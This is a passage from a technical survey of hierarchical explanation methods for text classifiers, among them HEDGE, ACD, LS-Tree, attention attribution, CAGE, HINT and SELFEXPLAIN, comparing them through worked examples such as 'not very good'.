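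Even when interactions can be estimated quickly, two hundred of them, some among four or five scattered words, are much harder to read than a coloured sentence. Both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues list this as a limitation. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a "persistent semantic gap" between SPEX's output and human understanding. It notes that SPEX's developers compared its interactions with passages that people had marked as relevant, but those marks don't show how the passages combine. Agreement with the marks can therefore confirm that SPEX found the relevant text, but not that it found the right interactions.

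## Building and drawing the hierarchy

A sentence of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ spans, so a twenty-word sentence has 210, which is too many scores to read. A tree that joins two groups at a time shows only 39 of them, but there are about 1.8 billion such trees for twenty words, even if only adjacent groups can be joined. Most methods therefore build one tree greedily, taking the step that looks best at each point and never undoing it.

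The result depends heavily on what counts as best, as the invented text "not very good" shows. The classifier's probability of "negative" was 0.50 with no words visible, 0.60 with only "not", 0.50 with only "very" and 0.10 with only "good". With two words visible, it was 0.60 for "not very", 0.90 for "not good" and 0.04 for "very good". It was 0.80 for the whole text.

### Four ways to choose the groups

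ACD, the method of Singh and colleagues, grows phrases from single words:

1. Score every word with CD and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top groups off the queue and add them to the tree. A cut-off, set at 90% for text, determines how close to the highest score a group must be.
3. Extend each of these groups by one adjacent word to form new candidates, and put the candidates in the queue. A candidate's priority is its own CD score minus the score of the group it grew from.
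4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tree contains every word.

Singh and colleagues call this priority an interaction score, but it doesn't subtract the added word's own effect. Suppose "dreadful" scores 2, "plot" scores 0, and the two words don't interact. Extending "plot" to "dreadful plot" still gets a priority of 2. ACD therefore tends to extend phrases to include words with strong effects, whether or not the words affect one another. Because it adds one word at a time, it never directly measures the interaction between two long phrases.

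HEDGE works in the opposite direction. It starts with the whole text as one span, tries every possible cut in every current span, and makes the cut where the interaction between the two pieces is lowest. After $n-1$ cuts only single words remain. "Not very good" offers two first cuts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{not} \mid \text{very good}: &\quad 0.80 - 0.60 - 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.66\\
\text{not very} \mid \text{good}: &\quad 0.80 - 0.60 - 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60
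\end{aligned}$$

HEDGE makes the second cut, so its diagram contains "not very" but not "very good".

Zhang and colleagues merge upwards from single words. At each step they join the two neighbours $a$ and $b$ with the highest interaction density:

$$r(a,b) = \frac{|B_{ab}|}{|B_{ab}| + |B_{a'a}| + |B_{bb'}| + |\phi_a| + |\phi_b|}$$

$B_{ab}$ is the interaction benefit between $a$ and $b$. The nodes $a'$ and $b'$ are the next neighbours on either side, and $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are the Shapley values of $a$ and $b$. A pair has a high density if its members interact strongly compared with their own effects and their interactions with the words around them. In the example, "very good" has a density of 0.34 and "not very" has a density of 0.03.

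Ju and colleagues also merge groups from the bottom up, but they consider every pair, adjacent or not, and join the one with the strongest interaction. Under leave-one-out scoring, "not" and "good" score much higher than any other pair.

| Method | Values compared | Two-word group in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.66 for a cut after "not", 0.60 for a cut after "very" | "not very" |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.03 for "not very", 0.34 for "very good" | "very good" |
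| Ju and colleagues | 0.08 for "not very", 0.20 for "very good", 1.32 for "not" with "good" | "not" with "good" |

The text has three possible pairs, and each of the three methods shows a different one. All three describe the same classifier, and the differences don't come from arithmetic errors. A single diagram therefore doesn't establish the order in which the classifier combines the words.

### What HEDGE does with opposing phrases

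Because HEDGE compares signed interactions, it can separate two words early when their combination counts against the predicted label. Suppose a review contains "plot not good", where "plot" has no effect on the classifier and the other two words behave as they did in classifier A. Leaving the rest of the review out of the calculation, the two possible cuts have these values:

| Cut | Review predicted negative | Review predicted positive |
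|---|---|---|
| "plot" / "not good" | 0 | 0 |
| "plot not" / "good" | +0.70 | −0.70 |

In the negative review, HEDGE separates "plot" and keeps "not good" together. In the positive review, it immediately cuts between "not" and "good", so the diagram would show "good" alone as a favourable word, with no sign that "not" reverses it.

This problem doesn't appear in the best-known HEDGE diagram, in which Chen and colleagues explain why BERT correctly labelled a review containing "not a bad" as positive. The combination supports the predicted label, so its interaction is positive and HEDGE keeps the phrase together. HEDGE is much less reliable for phrases that count against the prediction, which a reader would want to see when the classifier is wrong.

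Zhang and colleagues tested the problem on 2,048 small logical functions with eleven inputs, where the correct groups are known. Half the functions had AND groups joined by ORs, and half had OR groups joined by ANDs. The interaction between two inputs is +1 if they are joined by AND, because neither does anything alone, and −1 if they are joined by OR, because either one is enough. HEDGE recovered 99.8% of the true groups in the first half and none in the second. Zhang and colleagues' own method recovered 96.6% in the first half and 98.9% in the second.

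Ignoring the sign only partly fixes the problem. When Zhang and colleagues merged the neighbours with the largest absolute Shapley interaction, they recovered about 61% of the groups in both halves. This avoids the complete failure on OR groups but does worse than HEDGE on AND groups. The rest of the improvement presumably comes from dividing by the surrounding effects, as the density formula does. These functions are much simpler than a text classifier, so the percentages are weak evidence of accuracy on reviews, but the sign problem follows from the formula and should also occur with reviews.

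Ju, Zhang and colleagues made the same criticism in an earlier version of their paper, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022). They showed that HEDGE's interaction formula is a special case of their own, except that HEDGE's lacks the absolute value. They point out that without the absolute value, a method ignores groups that reduce each other's scores.

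### Cutting down or merging up

Chen and colleagues also tried merging upwards with HEDGE's interaction measure and found it worked worse. They illustrate this with an LSTM that labelled "a waste of good performance" negative. When they merged upwards, "waste" and "good" came together only at the top level, so no shorter phrase explained the prediction. When they cut downwards, "waste of good" stayed together at a middle level, and the diagram showed "waste" turning "of good" negative.

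They argue that interaction scores are less accurate at the bottom of a hierarchy because it contains many separate spans, and that early errors accumulate as merging continues. HEDGE's scores do have this accuracy problem, but largely because HEDGE takes a shortcut and counts only two neighbouring spans as context. The shortcut loses nothing in the first two cuts, because the text is then in at most three pieces. When merging upwards begins in a twenty-word sentence, however, there are 18 words outside each pair, and the shortcut ignores at least 16 of them. Methods that sample from all contexts avoid this problem but have sampling error.

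Errors can accumulate whether a hierarchy is built from the bottom up or the top down. Once HEDGE separates two words, no later step can rejoin them. Its early cuts also divide long spans, so a single interaction value between the two parts combines the effects of many words, some of which may cancel out.

The evidence from "a waste of good performance" is also weak, because it is a single sentence and "waste of good" is preferred because it makes sense to a reader. Zhang and colleagues' logical functions allow a better comparison, because one of the methods they tested merges upwards using the signed Shapley interaction. It and HEDGE both found 99.8% of the AND groups and none of the OR groups. At least on those functions, whether a method merged upwards or split downwards made no difference, and the results depended entirely on whether it used the interaction's sign.

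### Whether distant words may join

ACD, HEDGE and the trees of Zhang and colleagues all follow the connecting rule, which allows only neighbouring words to form a group. Ju and colleagues object that self-attention relates all the words in a text at once, so there is no special reason to expect a transformer to combine neighbours first. They also point to tasks that require comparing distant words. In an example from MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the important combination is "available" in one sentence and "has a" in the other. Under the connecting rule, these words can't form a group without everything between them.

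To test the rule, Ju and colleagues built three versions of their leave-one-out hierarchy for BERT. The first could merge any groups, the second could merge only neighbours, and the third merged groups at random. They replaced the highest-scoring words with padding and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. Accuracy fell fastest with the unrestricted version on both SST-2 and MNLI. The neighbours-only version still did better than the random version and ordinary word scores.

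This shows that the connecting rule misses some influential groups, but the test is biased towards the unrestricted version. A group's leave-one-out score is the fall in probability when that group is removed, and the test removes high-scoring groups and measures how much worse the classifier performs. A method with more groups to choose from should find groups whose removal does more damage. Even random merging slightly outperformed word scores on SST-2, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the greater chance of hitting a meaningful combination in a short sentence. So the test doesn't establish that the unrestricted tree is closer to how BERT combines words.

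Zhang and colleagues had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. During the first five merges for each SST-2 sentence, they checked whether any pair of non-adjacent groups had a higher density than the adjacent pair about to be merged. The table shows how often this happened.

| Merge | BERT | CNN | ELMo | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 12% | 19% |
| 5 | 3% | 7% | 16% | 14% |

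ELMo is a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. BERT has the lowest rates here, but it should have the highest if self-attention makes distant combinations more important.

However, the comparison favours adjacent pairs. For a non-adjacent pair, the denominator of the density includes up to four interactions with surrounding words instead of two, which lowers the density. The test also counts only cases where a distant pair ranks first, so it misses strong distant interactions that rank a close second. The invented example "not very good" would still count as an error, because "not" and "good" have a density of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for "very good".

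The two findings are compatible. Most of the strongest interactions in a short review may be between neighbours, but a tree that can't join distant words misses some important ones. It seems reasonable to keep the connecting rule for single review sentences, where it makes the diagram much easier to read, and to drop it for tasks like MNLI that compare two texts.

### Trees from a parser

Another option is to take the tree from grammar and use the classifier only for the scores. Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, run a parser on the sentence, which divides it into nested phrases. They then run the classifier once for each phrase with all the other words masked. Next they look for word scores that add up as closely as possible to the phrase results:

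$$\min_{\psi}\ \sum_{S} \Bigl[v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\psi_i\Bigr]^2$$

The sum covers every phrase $S$ in the tree, including single words. $v(S)$ is the classifier's output for the phrase minus its output for fully masked text, and $\psi_i$ is the score of word $i$. Chen and Jordan use log probabilities as the output.

If the classifier only added up a score for each word, the fit would be perfect. To locate the interactions, Chen and Jordan measure how much the word scores change when they add a phrase to the fit, leaving out any longer phrases that contain it. In "not very good", a parser would group "very good". If we use probabilities for simplicity, the single words score +0.10, 0 and −0.40. Adding "very good" lowers the scores of "very" and "good" by 0.02 each, for a signed interaction of −0.04. Adding the whole text then raises the three scores by 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08, for a signed interaction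 of +0.40. The explanation correctly places almost all the interaction where "not" meets "very good".

A fixed tree makes it easy to compare classifiers, because a difference between two diagrams can't come from different groupings. Chen and Jordan found that the strongest interactions occurred higher in the parse tree for BERT than for the other classifiers on all three review datasets. For texts with several sentences, LS-Tree joins the separate parse trees at a common root but ignores interactions between sentences.

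A classifier may not follow grammar. Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with a parser's for classifiers trained on SST-2 and on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. They used the unlabelled F1 score, which combines the share of their tree's groups that also appear in the parser's tree with the share of the parser's groups that appear in theirs.

| Tree | SST-2 | CoLA |
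|---|---|---|
| From BERT | 17.7 | 36.1 |
| From the LSTM | 29.1 | 12.7 |
| From the CNN | 11.7 | 15.2 |
| Random | 16.3 | 15.1 |
| Right-branching | 47.4 | 60.5 |

A right-branching tree splits off the first word, then the second, and so on to the end of the sentence. It needs no classifier, and it matches English grammar far better than any of the extracted trees because English phrases tend to branch to the right. On SST-2, BERT's trees are barely better than random ones.

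Zhang and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the interactions inside these networks differ greatly from human knowledge of language. Greedy merging and sampling errors would also lower the scores, and BERT had the largest sampling errors of the networks they tested. Sentiment classification may not require much grammar either, and BERT's score doubled on CoLA, which tests only grammar. Still, anyone who uses a parser's tree to explain a sentiment classifier can expect it to contain many phrases that the classifier doesn't treat as units. HEDGE also groups "waste of good" together, although "good" belongs grammatically with "performance".

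### How to read the diagrams

The table shows what two of the methods would display for "not very good". HEDGE's scores come from giving the classifier each span alone, and Ju and colleagues' come from leave-one-out. A positive score means the span supports the predicted label, "negative".

| Level | HEDGE | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Top | "not very good" +0.60 | "not very good" +0.30 |
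| Middle | "not very" +0.20, "good" −0.80 | "not … good" +0.30 |
| Bottom | "not" +0.20, "very" 0.00, "good" −0.80 | "not" +0.76, "very" −0.10, "good" +0.20 |

Every level of a HEDGE diagram covers the whole text, and each level has one more cut than the level above. The diagram is most informative where a span has a different colour from the two pieces below it. Here a weak +0.20 and a strong −0.80 combine to make +0.60, so the reversal happens where "good" joins the rest. The order of the cuts is also informative, but because of the sign problem, words that separate early may still interact strongly. The code released with the paper, UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, also saves the spans in order of importance, which may be more useful than the diagram for a long review.

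Ju and colleagues can't draw their groups as blocks, since the words in a group may be scattered across the text. Above the bottom level, they show only the newly formed group and its score. This keeps the diagram uncluttered, but the reader has to remember the earlier groups to know how the rest of the text is divided. In the version based on LIME, scores at different levels come from separate regressions and, as Ju and colleagues acknowledge, can't be compared. A darker colour at a higher level therefore doesn't necessarily mean a stronger effect.

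An ACD diagram shows the word scores in the bottom row, the phrases ACD has found in the rows above, and the prediction at the top. Singh and colleagues use one to investigate an LSTM's mistake. The LSTM correctly treated "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, but wrongly treated the combination as positive. The diagram suggests that the LSTM erred in weighing the two phrases against each other, which a list of word scores could not reveal.

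Zhang and colleagues draw an ordinary tree and print several measurements at each join. One is the density of unmodelled interactions, which estimates how much the join leaves out. It has the same denominator as $r(a,b)$, but its numerator adds up the interactions that $a$ and $b$ have with the nodes on either side of them.

Telling the reader what a diagram omits is useful, but this number counts only interactions with immediate neighbours. For "very good" in the example, it is 0.08, which looks low even though that join omits the strongest interaction in the text, between "not" and "good".

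LS-Tree colours the parse tree, but above the level of single words the colours show interactions instead of importance. A pale phrase is neutral in an ACD diagram, but in an LS-Tree diagram it may be strongly positive, with a score equal to the sum of its words' scores. Positive is blue in ACD's diagrams, red in LS-Tree's, and green in one of Chen and colleagues' diagrams, where red means negative.

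Two diagrams of the same prediction can also contradict each other. Chen and colleagues applied HEDGE and ACD to an LSTM that wrongly labelled a negative review positive. HEDGE showed "bravura" as positive and "emptiness" as negative, and ACD showed the reverse. Chen and colleagues count this as an error by ACD, judging by what the words mean to people. But the LSTM misclassified the review, so it might not have processed the words according to those meanings.

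### Cost and faster methods

The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. The table gives rough figures for a twenty-word sentence.

| Method | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| LS-Tree | about 40 |
| ACD | up to 210, using CD |
| Ju and colleagues, leave-one-out | about 1,200 |
| Ju and colleagues, LIME | 2,000 |
| HEDGE | about 3,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | over 100,000 |

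Saving earlier outputs would roughly halve the figure for leave-one-out. The LIME version needs no further runs after the first 2,000, but it has to fit a new regression for every group it removes, so Ju and colleagues stop it after ten levels. The last figure assumes 1,000 samples per Shapley value and two runs per sample, so the 19 neighbouring pairs take 114,000 runs before the first merge.

Two methods from 2024 aim mainly at speed. Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, argue that people will stop using explanations that take too long. Their method, HETSG, finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction of the interaction there, presumably towards the left or right, rather than going through all the word interactions. In tests with three models and six datasets, it was faster than all the methods they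 compared it with, but they describe the quality of its explanations only as competitive.

*PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) also drops the connecting rule. It first trains two matrices that map BERT's word vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space in which tree-like structures fit naturally. One matrix places texts near a point that represents their label, and the other reproduces the distances between words in a grammatical tree. PE then gives each pair of words a score that combines these distances with the pair's effect on the prediction, and joins the pairs with the lowest scores first. This is similar to building a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total score that connects all the points in a network.

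PE took an average of 2.2 seconds to build a tree for a Yelp review. On the same reviews, Ju and colleagues' method took 16.2 seconds with leave-one-out and 20.4 with LIME, and HEDGE took 70.3. PE is faster partly because it uses leave-one-out scores instead of Shapley values. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that averaging over many subsets is unnecessary because a trained language model can fill in missing words from context. Their argument seems doubtful, since the two kinds of score can be very different, as they were for classifier A.

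Another weakness of the cost formula is that it favors pairs with a large joint effect and does not subtract their separate effects, so two strong words can join early without interacting at all. In "not very good", this part of the formula, used alone, would join "not" with "very", because removing both lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.70. PE also needs trained matrices for each classifier, which Chen, Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

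Some researchers avoid the choice of spans by building the hierarchy into the classifier. In *Multi-Granular Text Encoding for Self-Explaining Categorization*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues include every n-gram (a run of $n$ words) in one structure, where longer n-grams reuse the calculations for shorter ones. Each n-gram gets a context-independent representation, and the classifier presents n-grams as evidence for its decision. They tested it on medical texts. Yan, Gui and He (2022) developed HINT, another classifier that gives hierarchical explanations of its decisions. They argue that words and phrases alone can't faithfully explain a model that builds up meaning in stages. Neither approach can explain an existing classifier.

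Some recent work on large language models fixes the units in advance instead of building a tree. *Shapley in Context* (2026) calculates Shapley values for words or n-grams when a language model rates the sentiment of financial text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) divides both the prompt and the response into sentences and trains a smaller model to estimate which sentences influenced which. Fixed units are practical for long texts, where a full hierarchy would have hundreds of levels. But if the units are sentences, the explanation can't show how words within a sentence, such as "not" and "good", interact.

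## Explanations that use the classifier's own layers

The diagrams in the previous section show which words a method groups together, but not where in the network those words combine. BERT could combine "not" with "good" in its second layer or its eleventh, and HEDGE might produce the same diagram either way. Contextual decomposition works through the network layer by layer, but it usually reports only the phrase's share of the final output.

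Researchers have tried two ways of showing the steps between the input text and the label. One is to trace how information moves through an already trained classifier. The other is to build a classifier with extra layers that produce an explanation along with the label.

### Phrases that form from layer to layer

*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces DeepNLPVis, an interactive tool that estimates mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The tool makes the same estimates for LSTMs, CNNs and transformers, so developers can compare these models.

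To find out how much a word contributes at a given layer, the tool adds random noise to the word's vector there, runs the remaining layers, and averages the change in the output:

$$\Delta s_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\frac{\varphi(h_i + \varepsilon) - s}{\sigma_s}\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$ at that layer, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $\varphi$ stands for the remaining layers, $s$ is the original output and $\sigma_s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the output for "positive" is 0.90, noise lowers it to 0.70 on average, and $\sigma_s$ is 0.25. Then $\Delta s_i$ is −0.8. Disrupting the word made "positive" less likely, so the word supports "positive". By default, the tool treats words with values between −0.02 and 0.02 as neutral. Averaging can make an important word look neutral if the noise raises the output in half the draws and lowers it in the other half.

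To find phrases, DeepNLPVis estimates how much information each word's vector contains about every input word. In the first layer, the vectors for "very" and "good" might each contain information only about their own word, which gives the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1). By the fourth layer, they might have exchanged information, changing the lists to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) and reducing the distance between them from 1.41 to 0.28. The tool clusters neighbouring words with similar lists and displays each cluster as a phrase. It also estimates how much information passes between non-adjacent words from one layer to the next.

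The diagram shows each word as a line running through the layers. A thicker line means a larger contribution, and the colour shows which label the word supports. Lines for words in the same phrase run close together, and curves connect distant words that exchange information. In one example, "good" turns negative at layer 6 after receiving information from "n't".

An expert used the tool to study a BERT classifier with 93.23% accuracy on SST-2. One negative review began "if this sappy script was the best the contest received" and later called the rejected scripts "astronomically bad". In layer 1, "contest received" formed a neutral phrase. By layer 6, the phrase had expanded to "was the best the contest received" and become positive. It turned negative in layer 7, when information from "if" reached it, and the expert concluded that BERT had interpreted the sentence structure correctly. An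 LSTM with ELMo word vectors also classified the review correctly, but it appeared to rely on strongly negative words like "reject" and "bad".

This account is more detailed than HEDGE could give, but the phrases mean something different. Two vectors can contain information about the same words without those words interacting in their effect on the label. "Good movie" could form a phrase even if "movie" had no effect on the label. The clustering at each layer also starts from the previous layer's clusters, which makes the phrases more stable but makes them more likely to appear to grow steadily. The conclusion about "if" comes from reading a diagram. Replacing "if" with another word and checking whether the phrase stayed positive would have tested it.

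The expert investigating "dvd" did intervene on the classifier's training. The word counted as negative in every layer and seemed to cause an error on a positive review. It occurred in 39 negative and 14 positive training examples, so the classifier had probably learned a coincidental association. The expert removed "dvd" and one similar word from the training data, corrected two inconsistent labels, and trained the classifier further. The classifier then got eight sentences right that it had previously got wrong. This supports the diagnosis, although further training can change predictions for other reasons. The other evidence is that the five experts Li and colleagues worked with said in interviews that the tool was informative. This shows that the tool is useful to developers, but not that the phrases it identifies are faithful to the network.

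### Attention links that affect the label

A transformer's attention weights show how much each word's vector takes from every other word's, but interactions can still be hard to explain from them. A BERT model with twelve layers and twelve heads per layer has 144 sets of weights for each text. A large weight also may not matter, because it doesn't show whether the information from the other word is relevant to the label or whether later layers use it.

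Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could give trained classifiers alternative attention weights and still get the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed other tests. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MNLI in which BERT predicted that one sentence contradicted another. In one attention head, the token separating the two sentences had links with large weights but almost no effect on the prediction. The links that mattered most connected "don't" in the first sentence with "I know" in the second.

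Their method, attention attribution, applies integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the words. It gradually raises all the weights in one layer from zero to their actual values and measures how sensitive the output is to each weight along the way:

$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

$A$ contains the layer's attention weights, $A_h$ contains those of head $h$, and $F$ is the model's output for a label. $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. In practice, Hao and colleagues add up the gradients at 20 points, which takes about one second for a text of 128 tokens on a 2017 graphics processor.

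Suppose a layer has three links that could matter. The first has a weight of 0.7 and no effect on the output. The other two have weights $a = b = 0.2$ and work only together, so that the output is $0.5 + 10ab = 0.9$. The score of the first link is zero despite its large weight. The score of each of the others is

$$0.2 \int_0^1 10 \times 0.2\alpha \, d\alpha = 0.2$$

The scores add up to 0.4, the amount the output rises when the weights go from zero to their actual values. But the method divides the joint effect equally between the two links, just as Shapley values divide an interaction between two words. Scoring links instead of words shows which positions exchange information but still hides interactions between the links.

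The starting point is also artificial. The weights for each word normally add up to 1, so a layer's weights are never all near zero during training. As with masked text, the network's behaviour at this starting point may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary input.

Hao and colleagues turn the link scores into a tree as follows:

1. Add up the scores from all the heads in each layer.
2. In every layer except the last, keep only links that score more than 40% of that layer's highest score.
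3. Take the word with the highest total score for its links to other words, and make it the top of the tree.
4. Work down from the second-last layer to the first, adding words that have a retained link to a word already in the tree.
5. Connect the words in the tree to BERT's classification token, whose vector the classifier uses to choose the label.

In a positive review that begins "seldom has a movie so closely matched", information from the first few words gathers at "has", and information from the later phrase "the spirit of a man" gathers at "spirit". Both then flow to "matched" and then to the classification token. Because the tree follows attention links, it can connect distant words without including everything between them. On SST-2, the retained links covered longer distances in later layers. On MNLI, they were mostly local in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, but much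 longer in the last three, where BERT seems to compare the two sentences.

The tree has scores for links but not for spans like "has a movie so closely", so it is not quite a hierarchical explanation. Its labels can also mislead. By layer 8, the vector at the position of "spirit" contains information from many other words, so a link to that position is not a link to the word "spirit" alone.

The evidence for the method comes mainly from removing attention heads. Keeping only the two highest-scoring heads in each layer gave nearly 97% accuracy, which is higher than the full model's accuracy on any of the four datasets. This is presumably because Hao and colleagues calculated the scores for the correct label, so the choice of heads depended on the answer. In a fairer test, they chose the heads using 200 separate examples. With 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60%, compared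 with about 40% for an earlier gradient-based method. So the scores identify important heads, but the tests don't show that the tree joins words in the order that BERT does, since many trees could contain links from the same heads.

### Graphs of generated sentences

When a large language model answers a question step by step, its final sentence may depend on the question mainly through the sentences it generated earlier. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that many explanation methods score only the prompt's direct effect and ignore this indirect one.

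Their method, CAGE, draws a graph whose nodes can be tokens or whole sentences. In their experiments they used sentences, which reduces the amount of computation. Each link runs from an earlier sentence to a later generated one. The link's strength comes from an existing scoring method, such as masking the earlier sentence. CAGE changes negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the links into each generated sentence add up to 1. It then follows all the paths back to the prompt:

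$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

$A$ contains the direct influences, $I$ is the identity matrix and $Y$ contains the total influences. The first term covers direct links, the second covers paths through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

In a made-up example, a prompt has two sentences, P1 and P2, and the model generates two sentences, G1 and G2. P1 has 90% of the influence on G1, and P2 has 10%. P1 has 10% of the direct influence on G2, P2 has 30%, and G1 has 60%. P2 therefore has three times as much direct influence on G2 as P1 does. When the influence that passes through G1 is included, P1 has 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 of the influence on G2, and P2 has 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

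Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They masked prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. In 80 comparisons on three datasets, the probability fell faster with CAGE than with direct influence alone. They also added irrelevant sentences to maths problems and checked whether the necessary sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. This second test is closer to measuring plausibility, because a model need not use the necessary sentences equally.

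CAGE's results depend heavily on the method used to score the links. For Llama 3 8B on the maths problems, CAGE gave an appropriate share to 50% of the necessary sentences when the links came from one masking method, but to only 15% when they came from integrated gradients. CAGE also can't represent a sentence that counts against the answer, because it discards negative influences. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them made the explanations less faithful, since positive and negative effects cancelled out along the paths. They describe the graph as a structured abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation. It shows which sentences influenced which, but not in which layers.

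### Topics as units

A classifier can be given extra layers that explain its predictions. This may avoid the uncertainties of tracing, because the explanation comes from the classifier itself. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) describes HINT, which takes this approach for whole documents. HINT builds its explanations from topics, such as a film's music or acting, which it learns without topic labels.

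HINT takes a document divided into sentences, with each word represented by a ready-made vector. For each sentence, a bidirectional LSTM produces a context vector $s_i$, using attention weights that tend to favour words related to the label, such as "worst". A separate network combines the word vectors with different weights and compresses the result into topic probabilities $z_i$. It learns topics by reconstructing the combined vector from these probabilities. Training also penalises reconstructions that resemble the context vector, so that the topics don't simply repeat the label.

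HINT then lets the sentences exchange information, with more passing between sentences on similar topics:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i \cdot z_k)}, \qquad s_i' = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_j e_{ij}\, W s_j\Bigr)$$

It averages the new sentence vectors and uses the average to predict the document's label.

HINT's explanation has three levels. The bottom level highlights words related to the label and words related to the topic. The middle level gives each sentence a topic and a label. The top level groups the sentences by topic, so a reader can see, for example, that a review is negative because of its comments on the actors and the plot.

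HINT was slightly more accurate than the ordinary classifiers that Yan and colleagues trained:

| Classifier | IMDB film reviews | Yelp patient reviews | Guardian news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87.3% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| BERT | 87.6% | 97.5% | 94.3% |
| HINT | 89.1% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

The comparison with BERT is not very strong. BERT could read only the first 512 tokens of each document, and the Guardian articles averaged 1,024 words. Its result on IMDB is also low. Sekhon and colleagues, discussed below, got 91.9% on it with an ordinary BERT classifier, though they prepared the data differently.

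The topics have surprisingly little influence on the label. The product $z_i \cdot z_j$ lies between 0 and 1, so a sentence on exactly the same topic gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a sentence on a completely different one. In a ten-sentence review, if three of the other nine sentences share a given sentence's topic, the remaining six still get 42% of the weight among those nine. When Yan and colleagues removed the exchange between sentences, accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points on each set of reviews and 0.5 on the news articles. The groups of sentences may still help a reader understand a film review.

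HINT gets its sentence labels by feeding each context vector directly into its final classification layer, which was trained to classify averages of sentence vectors that already contain information from other sentences. As with direct feed, the layer's output for a sentence alone may differ from that sentence's effect on the document's label.

Yan and colleagues tested the words HINT identifies as important by removing them and measuring the loss of accuracy. They compared HINT with VMASK, which adds a layer that learns to filter out unimportant words. Removing the 60 most important words from HINT's topics for the whole collection reduced HINT's accuracy by 4.6%, while removing VMASK's top 60 words reduced VMASK's accuracy by 2.3%. But HINT did worse than VMASK when the researchers instead removed the words with the highest weights in either of HINT's two sentence networks, so the evidence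 is weaker for the words that HINT highlights in an individual document.

Three evaluators also rated explanations of 100 documents on a five-point scale. HINT scored 4.28 for "faithfulness" and VMASK scored 4.06. The evaluators judged whether the explanation would lead a reader to the predicted label, so these scores are not evidence of how the classifier reached that label.

### Phrases from the text and from the training data

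*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) works with phrases from a parse tree. It starts with a transformer, either RoBERTa (BERT with an improved training procedure) or the similar XLNet. It represents each phrase by a vector $u_j$, the average of its words' vectors in the last layer, and the whole sentence by $u_S$, the vector of the classification token. An ordinary classification layer predicts the label from $u_S$.

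Two extra layers provide the explanation. The local layer computes a label distribution for each phrase and compares it with the actual prediction:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_j &= \text{softmax}\bigl(W_v\,[g(u_j) - g(u_S)] + b_v\bigr)\\
r_j &= P(\hat{y}) - s_j(\hat{y})
\end{aligned}$$

Here $g$ is a ReLU, $P(\hat{y})$ is the probability of the predicted label and $r_j$ is the phrase's score. Rajagopal and colleagues interpret $s_j$ as the prediction without the phrase. If the probability of "positive" is 0.95 in the classifier's output and 0.60 in $s_j$, the phrase's score is 0.35.

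The global layer stores all the phrases from the training set and retrieves the ones whose vectors are most similar to the sentence's vector. For a review complaining about the lack of a compelling narrative, it retrieved "empty theatres" and "tumble weed".

On SST-2, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.1% with RoBERTa and from 93.4% to 94.6% with XLNet. On the other four datasets, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4. The SST-2 figures come from the 872 development sentences, so RoBERTa's gain amounts to about three more sentences classified correctly. The extra layers at least don't seem to harm accuracy.

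It is much less clear that $s_j$ is the prediction without a phrase. The formula doesn't mask anything, and by the last layer self-attention has mixed information from the whole sentence into the phrase's vector, so subtracting one vector from the other can't cleanly remove the phrase. The local layer is also trained to predict the correct label from a weighted sum of the $s_j$ distributions. This rewards the layer for making the prediction "without" a phrase as confident as the prediction with it, which would bring the phrase's score close to zero.

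The local scores can also be fragile. For "it's a very charming and often affecting journey", the top phrases were "often affecting" and "very charming". When the researchers removed "very" and added "of people" at the end, "of people" became the top phrase, though it seems unlikely to be the strongest reason to call a review positive.

In one of several tests of the explanations, Rajagopal and colleagues trained a new BERT classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. It reached 84% accuracy with the local phrases and 93% with the retrieved ones, compared with 90% for the full text. The higher score for retrieved phrases than for the full text is a reason for caution. The global layer is trained to choose phrases that reveal the label, so "bravo" could indicate a positive prediction without having influenced it.

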